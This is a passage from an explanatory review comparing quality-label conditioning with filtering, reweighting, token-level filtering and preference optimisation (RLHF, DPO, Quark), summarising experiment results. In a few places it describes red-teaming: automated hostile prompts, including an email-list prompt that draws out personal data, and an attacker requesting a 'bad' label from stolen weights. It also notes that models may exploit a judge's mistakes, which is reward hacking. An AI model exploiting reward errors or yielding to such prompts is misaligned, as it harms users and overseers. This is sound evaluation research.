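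The run with labels on all text fits this explanation. Its labels no longer single out the Crane text, and its gain over ordinary training is 0.2 points on MATH and 2.3 on HumanEval, compared with 12.0 and 13.3 when only the Crane text has labels. Cui and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gain to the judge's scores being noisier for web pages, though both explanations could be true.

The models trained further on one collection are evidence on the other side. All their recent training text came from a single source, so even the ordinary model should have picked up its style. The best label still beat ordinary training by 8.2 points on GSM8K, 10.1 on MATH, 9.2 on HumanEval and 11.0 on MBPP. The label's quality level clearly mattered in mathematics, where changing it from low to medium-high raised the MATH score from 34.4% to 49.0%. In code, part of the benefit came from having any label.

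No independent group appears to have repeated the NVIDIA experiments. Castillo and colleagues have since trained models with content labels, but their results don't show whether quality labels improve mathematics or code.

### Critiques as prompts

To find good critiques for the prompts, Cui and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude search the critiques in the training data and write representative examples for each score, 27 for mathematics and 23 for code. The examples range from "High quality content" to long descriptions of expert work. The researchers then tried these critiques on the actual tests and reported the best results.

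The ordinary model went through the same search, with no critique as one of the options. Its average rose from 46.8% to 49.6%, although it had never trained on critiques attached to documents. Its MATH score rose by 9.1 points and its HumanEval score by 8.8. Some of the effect of a quality request therefore doesn't require such training, presumably because ordinary web text also contains praise followed by good work.

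The model trained on critiques scores 6.1 points higher than this better-prompted baseline, and the model trained on levels scores 3.5 points higher. On the four multiple-choice tests, the ordinary model with critique prompts scores 55.6%, slightly above the 55.3% of the model trained on levels.

Choosing the best of 50 prompts by their scores on the test questions also favours prompts that did well by luck, so both models' scores are probably higher than a developer would get by settling on a critique beforehand. The comparison between the models is still reasonably fair, because the ordinary model had the same number of chances.

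In the training runs on a single collection, critiques did worse than levels on three of the four tests. They reached 46.8% on GSM8K, 46.1% on MATH and 47.5% on MBPP, where the best levels reached 52.1%, 49.0% and 60.6%. On HumanEval critiques were slightly ahead, at 45.9% compared with 44.8%. Cui and colleagues blame the MBPP result on their general-purpose rubric, which produces critiques of code that have little to do with whether the code works.

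### Stronger models

A method that helps a lightly trained model may do little for one that has seen far more text. To test this, Cui and colleagues took checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter model after 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of training. They trained each on up to 34 billion more tokens, using Crane Math for the mathematics tests and Swallow Code for the programming tests, and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

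| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| with ordinary further training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| with labelled further training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| with ordinary further training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| with labelled further training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

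At 12 trillion tokens, the labelled model outscored the model given ordinary further training on every test. On HumanEval, it also outscored the model that had seen 18 trillion tokens of general text.

At 18 trillion tokens, both kinds of further training made the model worse at mathematics, but labels reduced the loss. The labelled version lost 4.6 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH, while the ordinary one lost 13.8 and 11.5. The starting model may already have learned from better material than Crane Math contains. In code, labelled training raised HumanEval by 11.0 points over the starting checkpoint but lowered MBPP by 4.3.

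Cui and colleagues also note that their labels stay fixed while the model improves. A distinction that helps a weak model may be of little use to a stronger one, so they suggest rescoring the data from time to time.

### After fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments began with the 7.5-billion-parameter models trained on Dolmino. The labelled model continued with labelled conversations and the ordinary model with unlabelled ones. Labels raised the average score on twelve tests from 36.5% to 37.7% when the models were fine-tuned on a general dataset, from 49.2% to 50.0% with OpenThinker, a carefully selected set of reasoning examples, and from 43.7% to 45.4% with a set of long examples. Using labels from pairwise comparison on the long examples raised the 45.4% to 46.1%. The judge's instructions also changed, so the extra 0.7 points may come from checking the answers as much as from comparing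 examples in pairs.

These gains of about 1 to 2 points are not additional to the earlier ones, because they include whatever remained of the lead the labelled models had before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, that lead had been 11.5 or 38.8 points, depending on how much of the text carried labels. After fine-tuning, the ordinary models scored between 82.2% and 86.6%, and the labelled models were ahead by only 0.1 to 1.2 points.

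Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions clearly and completely. The label seems to have achieved some of that earlier, by pointing the model towards text that works through problems carefully. That would be useful to someone who uses a model before fine-tuning. For a finished assistant, the gain is closer to 1 or 2 points than to the 6 in the pretraining results.

### Why coarse labels did nothing in earlier work

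Despite an apparent contradiction, the NVIDIA results agree with Fan and colleagues' finding that coarse quality scores gave no benefit, as long as no label is requested. Fan and colleagues measured 46.6% with coarse scores in training and 46.7% without, and Cui and colleagues measured 46.8% in both cases.

The training effect may be so small because a label can lower the loss only slightly, which puts little pressure on the model to learn anything differently. Castillo and colleagues show that a label can lower the model's best possible loss only by the information it adds about the coming text, beyond what the preceding text already provides. A label with three equally likely values carries at most 1.6 bits and one with five carries at most 2.3, spread over the whole document.

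In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that training with web addresses or two-digit scores helped even when the prompt included neither. Both can carry information, but blank tokens, which carry none, also helped a little, so information can't be the full explanation.

The two studies' results differ once a user requests high quality. The request raised the average score by 0.4 points for Fan and colleagues and by 6.3 for Cui and colleagues. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of tests. All nine of Fan and colleagues' tests measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer, and none requires a written solution. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, requesting medium-high quality raised scores by an average of 11.3 points on the four tests with written solutions, but only 1.1 on the four multiple-choice tests. Both studies found small effects on the two tests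 they share. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose by 0.3 points in one study and 1.6 in the other, while scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell by 0.7 in one and rose by 1.2 in the other.

Worked examples in the prompt may also matter. Fan and colleagues gave the model five before each question when they requested high quality, whereas Cui and colleagues gave none. Good examples show the model what kind of answer to write, which leaves less for a label to add. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with web addresses. Without examples, a trivia site's address raised scores on four tests by about 3.5 points on average, while with five examples, the invented addresses raised the average over ten tests by 0.5 points.

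The data and models differed too. FineWeb-Edu covers a narrower range of quality than NVIDIA's data, and Fan and colleagues' model had a fifth as many parameters. Their labels also covered nearly all the training text, so they could not mark a particular source the way the labels on the Crane text did.

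## Labelling compared with filtering and reweighting

A developer who has scored a collection of text could simply discard the low-scoring part. In an ideal case, labelling and filtering give the same result. Suppose the judge marks every text good or bad, and let $q$ be the model. With the label itself left out of the loss, labelled training maximises

$$P(\text{good})\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{good}}\left[\log q(x \mid \text{good})\right] + P(\text{bad})\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{bad}}\left[\log q(x \mid \text{bad})\right].$$

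Filtered training maximises only the good-text part of this sum. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, learning from bad text doesn't change what the model writes under the "good" label, so labelling and filtering reach the same optimum. Both also reproduce the judge's mistakes.

Real training departs from this ideal because data are finite and the model uses the same parameters for both labels. A developer may also want one model that can produce text at several levels of quality, which filtering can't provide.

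### What the discarded text can teach

Suppose 350 of the 10,000 pages in a collection are good, and each page uses the word "however" once. On the good pages, a comma follows it half the time. A model trained only on those 350 pages will typically misjudge that share by about 2.7 percentage points, by chance. With all 10,000 pages, the typical error falls to 0.5 points if the bad pages use the comma equally often. If the bad pages use it 60% of the time, the estimate from all the pages is about 59.7%, nearly ten points too high.

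A network trained on labelled text can ignore the label for patterns that don't depend on quality, such as comma use, and use it for patterns that do, such as errors in arithmetic. But it has to learn from the data which patterns depend on the label.

Even very bad text can improve a model. Mohri and colleagues took extra web documents, shuffled the words in each, and added them to their sample of raw web text. This made a 15-million-parameter model worse at predicting clean text. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they amounted to eight times the original sample. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" are related.

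Without labels, the larger model must have distinguished the two kinds of document by their text alone. A label adds the most information when quality isn't yet clear from the text, such as at the start of an answer.

### How often the good text repeats

Let $D$ be the number of tokens in the collection, $f$ the good share and $T$ the number of tokens in the training run. A filtered run goes through the good text

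$$\frac{T}{fD}$$

times. If the top tier makes up 3.5% of the text, as in Swallow Code, it holds 3.5 billion tokens in a collection of 100 billion, and a run of 100 billion tokens repeats it about 29 times. A labelled run of the same length reads the whole collection once.

Filtering looks much better when the collection is larger than the training run. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, the same tier holds 350 billion, so the filtered run never has to repeat a page. A labelled run on a random sample of 100 billion tokens would include only 3.5 billion from that tier.

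Between these extremes, the choice depends on how much a model can still learn from repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that returns diminish after about four passes. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) built on this finding in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens of strictly filtered web text and varied how much of it was distinct. The combined score on 22 tasks was 0.550 after one pass over fresh text and 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and limits memorisation, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. With that change, ten passes over the strictly filtered text gave better results than one pass over the less strictly filtered collection it came from, which was ten times as large.

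*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found something similar for German, where good text is scarcer. A one-billion-parameter model gained 2.08 points when its training on the same selected text increased from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens. These results support filtering at moderate levels of repetition, but they don't show that 29 passes would work. Fang and colleagues expect heavy repetition to do worse than the looser collection when data are much scarcer than compute. Their comparison also doesn't show how well the looser collection would have done with labels.

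Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from small models that training on an unfiltered web collection of 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is roughly 200 million times the compute of NVIDIA's main experiment, so for now the argument for skipping filtering applies mainly to small collections.

Reweighting offers a compromise, and the simplest way to reweight is to copy documents. Fang and colleagues drew 138 billion training tokens from filtered web text, using a quality score to decide how many copies of each document to include. One copy of each of the highest-scoring documents worked best when they had trillions of tokens to choose from. With only 280 billion, they did best by including some lower-scoring documents too and giving the higher-scoring ones more copies.

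### Choosing the level after training

A filter fixes the standard of quality before training, and the best standard is hard to guess. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) built a good collection large enough to train on without repeats, used it as the example of quality for another round of selection, and kept the top 1%. The score rose from 50.1% to 53.8%, so stricter selection helped even though good data were plentiful. In the NVIDIA experiments, by contrast, the highest label was often not the best one to request. With labels, a developer can find the best level after training, just by testing the model.

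### The comparison by Korbak and colleagues

Korbak and colleagues made the first comparison of these methods for language models in 2023. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens, for three separate aims: to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal data such as email addresses, and to write Python that follows the official style guide. The text came from 1.95 million general documents for the first two aims and 1.5 million Python files for the third.

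In the table, a document $x$ consists of segments $x^1, x^2, \ldots$, which are sentences or lines of code. $R(x^i)$ is a segment's score, $\bar R(x)$ is the document's average score, and $t$ is a threshold.

| Method | Quantity to maximise for each document |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $\log p(x)$ |
| Filtering | $\log p(x)$ if $\bar R(x) > t$, otherwise 0 |
| Good and bad labels | $\log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots)$, with $c^i$ = good if $R(x^i) \ge t$ |
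| Unlikelihood | $\sum_{R(x^i) > t} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{R(x^i) \le t} \sum_j \log\left(1 - p(x^i_j \mid \ldots)\right)$ |
| Reward-weighted regression | $\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | $\sum_i \sum_j e^{(R(x^i) - V^i_j)/\beta} \log p(x^i_j \mid \ldots)$, plus a term that trains $V$ |

In the last row, $V^i_j$ is the model's prediction of the segment's score at token $j$. Subtracting it gives more weight to segments that score higher than the model predicted from the preceding text.

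All the methods had the same token budget, so the filtered models trained on their remaining documents several times. Filtering also worked on whole documents, whereas labelling worked on single sentences or lines. If a page has 19 polite sentences and one insult, a filter has to keep or drop all 20, while labelling can mark only the insult as bad. Since document labels worked substantially worse than sentence labels, some of labelling's advantage in this study may come from the smaller units. A fairer comparison would use a filter that skips only the bad sentences when computing the loss.

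### What labels gained and what they cost

Korbak and colleagues measured offensive language by having each model write 4,096 short samples and scoring them with the classifier that had scored the training text. The average probability of being offensive was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels, about a thirteenth as high. Because the same classifier scored both the training text and the samples, these figures don't include offensive text that it fails to recognise.

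Filtering was the strongest alternative to labelling. It came first or second on every aim and produced fewer style violations in code than labelling did. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive language but hardly at all for the other two aims. The weighted methods improved only slightly on ordinary training.

Korbak and colleagues measured general ability partly by comparing the probabilities that their models and GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, gave to text written by GPT-3. For code, they used a version of Codex instead. By this measure, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on personal data and code. Labels offered the best compromise between general ability and avoiding unwanted output on offensive language and code, and no other method was better at both on personal data. The measure favours ordinary training because OpenAI trained GPT-3 that way.

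They also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table shows average scores. A network with no pretraining scores 53.4.

| Method | Trained to avoid offensive language | Trained to avoid personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Good and bad labels | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
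| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Labelling and filtering differ by only 0.4 and 1.1 points here, and the typical spread between repeated fine-tuning runs is 0.5 to 0.9 points. Filtering therefore did little damage to what the models had learned about language.

The results are a poor test of reweighting. For offensive language, Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in reward-weighted regression, with scores from −1 (certainly offensive, according to the classifier) to 0 (clean). A sentence that scores −1 still counts 37% as much as a clean one. For personal data, they set $\beta$ to 10, and the score was minus the number of items found per character. A 50-character sentence containing one email address scores −0.02, so it counts 99.8% as much as a clean sentence, and the method is almost the same as ordinary training. They chose these settings to balance clean output against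 general ability, so stronger weighting presumably reduced general ability too much.

Batch size may be another explanation for the low GLUE scores for weighting. In the runs on offensive language, both weighted methods used batches 16 times as large as ordinary training, and so made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. In the runs on personal data, where the batch sizes were equal, advantage weighting did not lower the score and reward weighting lowered it by two points.

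### Where filtering won

Filtering did better on code. When Korbak and colleagues counted how many HumanEval problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts, only filtering matched ordinary training. Labelling did no better than filtering or either weighted method, and sometimes did worse.

The way the researchers used the labels may partly explain the poor HumanEval result. In that test, they gave the model "good" once at the start and prevented it from writing either label afterwards, so every later line lacked the label it would have had in training. In the style test, where labelling did better, the model could write "good" before each line. The scores also measured only style, so a "good" label was weak evidence that a program would work.

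### Hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues then looked for prompts that would bring out the unwanted behaviour. In each of ten rounds, an OpenAI model wrote 20 new prompts, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. Labelling and filtering held up best overall. On offensive language and personal data, the average score of models trained on labelled text stayed up to ten times lower than that of ordinarily trained models. But the attacks kept improving against every method through the tenth round.

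With the most effective prompts found, the labelled model did better than the ordinary model on offensive language but worse on personal data. For offensive language, the worst prompt led to an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the labelled model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. For personal data, the worst prompt led to 0.058 items per character from the labelled model, compared with 0.036 from the ordinary model. This prompt was a list of five similar email addresses, and the obvious continuation is another address. In training, the label "good" almost never came before a sentence with an email address that the detector recognised, so the labelled model had little experience of that combination.

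### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually train a model on ordinary text first and correct its behaviour afterwards. To test this order, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the rest. On personal data, labels from the start gave 0.0013 items per character. Using the scores for the last half gave 0.0018, and using them for the last tenth gave 0.0023. (The paper gives the length of the last tenth as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for 330 million.)

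Labelling from the start also made the models harder to attack. On personal data, it took ten rounds of hostile prompts to bring a model labelled from the start to the score that a model with late labels had after one. Even a tenth of training is far more than developers normally spend on fine-tuning, so the comparison favoured late labelling in that respect. However, the models with late labels were trained on less labelled text, so these runs don't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more labels.

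### Discarding the lower tiers of mathematics

In 2026, Cui and colleagues tested whether the lower-scoring text is worth keeping. They trained their 7.5-billion-parameter model further on Crane Math, using only the top tier, the top two or the top three, for one, two, four or eight passes. They plotted the resulting models' scores against total compute, because a pass over three tiers uses more compute than a pass over one.

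On GSM8K and MATH, models trained on more tiers scored higher at the same compute, and the gap grew as training continued. With the top tier alone, scores fell once compute passed about $10^{21}$ operations, while the other two versions kept improving. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

All three versions kept their quality labels, so the experiment shows the harm from discarding data but not the benefit of labels. Measuring that benefit would also have required training on the same three selections without labels. An unlabelled model might have gained just as much from the extra tiers, which would fit Mohri and colleagues' results. The test also stops at the third tier, so it doesn't show whether the two lowest tiers help.

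The decline began within eight passes, though Fang and colleagues found more passes than that worthwhile for web text. They had raised the weight decay to allow for repetition, whereas Cui and colleagues kept theirs at 0.1. A developer who tuned training for repeated text might get more from the top tier than this experiment suggests.

### Filtering recorded behaviour

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from the robot and game tasks where return conditioning began. Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with percentile behaviour cloning, which imitates only the highest-return part of the data and uses no return labels.

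| Task | All data, with returns | Best 10%, cloned | Best 40%, cloned | All data, cloned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, mean of eight datasets | 54.9 | 56.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

(The paper gives 56.1 for the Decision Transformer's mean on the robots, but its individual scores average 54.9.)

On the robot tasks, cloning the best tenth of the data did as well as conditioning on returns. On the two Atari games it failed badly, and even cloning all the data worked better than cloning the best 40%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since the best tenth of an Atari dataset is only 50,000 steps, too few for learning to play from screen images.

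The number of good examples can't be the whole explanation, though. In the maze with the key and the door, random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 random episodes contain about 31 successes. Cloning only those successes gave a success rate of 69.9%, compared with 71.8% for the Decision Transformer trained on all 1,000 episodes. With ten times as many episodes, cloning was slightly ahead, with 95.1% against 94.6%. The Decision Transformer apparently learned little from the failed episodes in such a simple maze. In Atari, by contrast, even a poor player produces thousands of images of the ball and the paddle, and a network can learn from them what matters on the screen.

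In 2025, Omori and colleagues cloned good episodes with a small network, which beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine D4RL datasets with delayed rewards. In a more direct test, they trained the Decision Transformer itself on only the good episodes, changing the data but not the architecture. Its average score on D4RL fell from 75.4 to 72.9, so the poorer episodes may have helped a little, though scores varied widely between runs, with average spreads of 6 and 11 points.

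They also used two tasks from Robomimic, a collection of recorded robot-arm attempts. In one, the arm lifts a cube, and 244 of 1,500 attempts succeed. In the other, it moves a can into a bin, and 716 of 3,900 succeed. Every successful attempt has the same return, so after filtering, the return no longer distinguishes one attempt from another. The comparison is therefore between filtering and labelling with the same network. Filtering had the higher average success rate, 91% against 86%, and nearly all of the difference came from the can task, where success rose from 79% to 89%. The small network trained on the same successes averaged 89% and took about a third as long to train as the Decision Transformer.

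Language models probably resemble the Atari case more than the robot tasks. The Robomimic networks take as input 18 or 22 numbers describing the arm's position, and a few hundred successful attempts cover those positions fairly well. A language model has to learn grammar, facts and the meanings of words, much of which poor text also contains. That is a reason to keep the poor text, but labelling is only one way to do so. Given the robot results, filtering seems worth trying first when fine-tuning on a narrow task with plenty of good examples.

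### Filtering to keep a model ignorant

Labelling is the wrong method when a developer wants to keep the model from learning something at all. The training objective includes the term $\log q(x \mid \text{bad})$, which trains the model to write the unwanted text when given the "bad" label. Blocking that label helps only while the developer controls how the model runs.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how well filtering achieves this aim. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu. The method filters single tokens:

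$$\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the text.

Whole documents are a coarse unit for separating medical text from other text. About 77% of the documents contain at least one medical token. A document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled individual tokens. They identified the medical features in a sparse autoencoder, used them to label a sample of text, and trained a small classifier on that sample to label the rest.

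In the largest models, token removal reduced the ability to predict medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering reduced it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

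The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text to see how quickly they could catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to recover as one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, a method for making models forget. An attacker who has a labelled model's weights might not need to fine-tune at all, because requesting the bad label could be enough.

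Timing also matters for filtering, which was about a tenth as effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. Errors in the token labels also made filtering much less effective, because the model learns some medicine from every medical passage the filter misses. A developer can compensate by removing doubtful tokens as well, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

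Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about, but that this depends on how its training data was filtered. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to decide which questions to refuse.

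That explanation probably doesn't extend to offensive language, which is mostly ordinary words. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less offensive text became worse at recognising it. Filtering therefore seems better suited to removing a body of knowledge than a style of writing. It is also untested at the scale of current models. A much larger model might learn a filtered subject from the few passages a classifier misses, or from documents a user puts in the prompt.

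## Labelling compared with preference optimisation

Preference optimisation directly makes bad answers less likely relative to better ones, unlike filtering and labelling. Developers usually do this after pretraining, using answers the model wrote.

### A reward with a penalty for drifting

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed people four continuations of the same text, all written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and asked them to pick the best. They trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. GPT-2 then wrote many more continuations, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO made the high-scoring ones more likely.

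For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x, y)$, this training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original. The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted. It is zero if nothing has changed, and the penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Without the penalty, the model could end up writing incoherent text that happens to get a high score. The judge has only seen text like the original model's, so its scores become less reliable as the model drifts.

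The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same exponential weighting that reward-weighted regression applies to training examples.

### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can aim for this solution without a separate judge or reinforcement learning, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. Their method, DPO, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. They first solved the equation above for the reward:

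$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

They then assumed that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards, through the formula that Cui and colleagues used for comparing documents in pairs. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the model's own probabilities:

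$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right), \qquad z = \beta\left[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\right], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $d(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The push is stronger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The step has a weight of 0.88 if $z$ is −2 and 0.12 if $z$ is 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can break down without this weighting.

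DPO also avoids a problem that unlikelihood training had with the ten Python files, where it made the word `return` less likely. The correct line and the faulty line both begin with `return items[`, and the log-probabilities of those shared tokens cancel in DPO's loss, so only the tokens after the bracket matter. But because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability drops more.

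Unlike preference optimisation, labelling trains the model to produce the rejected answer when given the label "bad". No term in the training objective lowers the answer's probability under the label "good". It becomes rare there only because good answers take up the probability, so how rare it becomes depends on how many good answers the model has seen for similar prompts.

### Three answers with different scores

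Suppose the original model gives three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a judge scores them 0, 1 and 2. The table compares ideal models.

| Model | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Labelled, requesting at least 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Labelled, requesting exactly 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
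| Exponential solution, $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Exponential solution, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

A request for a reward of at least 1 removes the worst answer but leaves the other two in their original ratio of three to one, because the label doesn't distinguish between them. The exponential solution makes the worst answer less likely without removing it, and makes the best one more likely. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens both effects. With $\beta$ at 0.55, the exponential solution's KL divergence matches that of the request for at least 1, but its average reward is 1.51 instead of 1.25 because it uses every difference in reward.

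A finer label would allow stronger optimisation. Requesting a label of exactly 2 gets the best answer every time, but only a tenth of the original model's answers have that label, so coverage is worse. Developers who use preference optimisation can keep lowering $\beta$, though this also makes the model more likely to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The two methods are closely related. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, show that conditioning on a label solves the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and the reward

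$$r(x, y) = \log P(\text{label} \mid x, y).$$

In the example, this reward is 0 for the two answers that meet the request and minus infinity for the other one. Guidance with weight $w$ raises the label's probability to the power $w$, so it acts like a penalty weight of $1/w$. Guidance can therefore give a labelled model some of the adjustable strength of RLHF, but it has no effect in this example because the label's probability is always 0 or 1.

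### Scores or pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, which most web text doesn't contain. Labelling can use a single document, but a given score has to indicate the same quality whatever the prompt.

People find it easier to compare texts than to score them. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent scores when the differences were small. On artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy. When members of the research team independently chose the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

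A judge trained only on comparisons isn't suitable for labelling answers to different prompts. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no comparison, so the training data can't rule out such a shift. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the shift makes no difference to the RLHF solution, but it does affect labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another.

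Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had people score answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement between raters on helpfulness was initially 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers clarified the instructions, used at least three raters per answer and discarded about half of all ratings, which raised agreement to 0.791. They ended up with 21,362 scored answers.

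They could also turn these scores into pairs for DPO, by preferring the more helpful of two answers to the same prompt. Pairs with equal scores had to be dropped, leaving 7,221 of about 10,100 training pairs. Labelled training can still use tied answers, including pairs in which both are good.

### Quark: new samples in every round

Quark, introduced by Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applies labelling to a model's own output. The first experiment aimed to make GPT-2 less offensive. The model wrote continuations for 85,000 prompts, and Perspective, Google's service for rating comments, scored them. Training then repeated three steps:

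1. Sort all the scored texts and divide them into five equal groups, each with its own label.
2. Train the model on texts from all five groups with their labels in front, and penalise it for drifting from the original.
3. Put the best label in front of the prompts, have the model write new continuations, score them and add them to the collection.

The labels are ranks within the collection, so the best label marks better text as the collection improves. In the three-answer example, a model conditioned on a reward of at least 1 writes the top answer a quarter of the time. If the best label then covers the top quarter of its new answers, the next round produces only the top answer. Quark improves more slowly because it keeps the older texts and penalises drift from the original model.

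Each model in the table wrote 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity is lower when a larger model gives the text a higher probability, so it roughly measures fluency.

| Test | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one offensive continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, for story-writing prompts | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity on the first set of prompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
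| Positive continuations of negative prompts, after training for positive text | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts, after training for negative text | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

Quark beat PPO on every row, but by small margins on the first set of prompts. Perspective supplied both the training scores and the test scores. When people compared the two models' continuations of those prompts, they judged each model less offensive in 12% of cases, but they found Quark more fluent in 28% and PPO more fluent in 18%.

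Quark and PPO both keep collecting new text, so these results don't show that labelling a fixed dataset can match PPO. Lu and colleagues also ran Quark with all of its samples drawn from the original GPT-2, which is much closer to offline training. This version produced offensive continuations for 18.3% of validation prompts, compared with 3.5% for the full method. Labels on the original model's text made a large difference, and new samples cut the remaining rate to about a fifth of its value.

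Another test trained without labels on only the best group, with new samples each round. The offensive rate was 14.6%, so training with labels reduced offensive text more than filtering alone. But when Lu and colleagues trained on the best group with its label, the rate dropped to 1.4%, while perplexity rose to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. It's unclear why these two runs differed so much, since a label that never changes gives the model no information about quality. With the full method, dividing the texts into more groups made the output less offensive and slightly less fluent.

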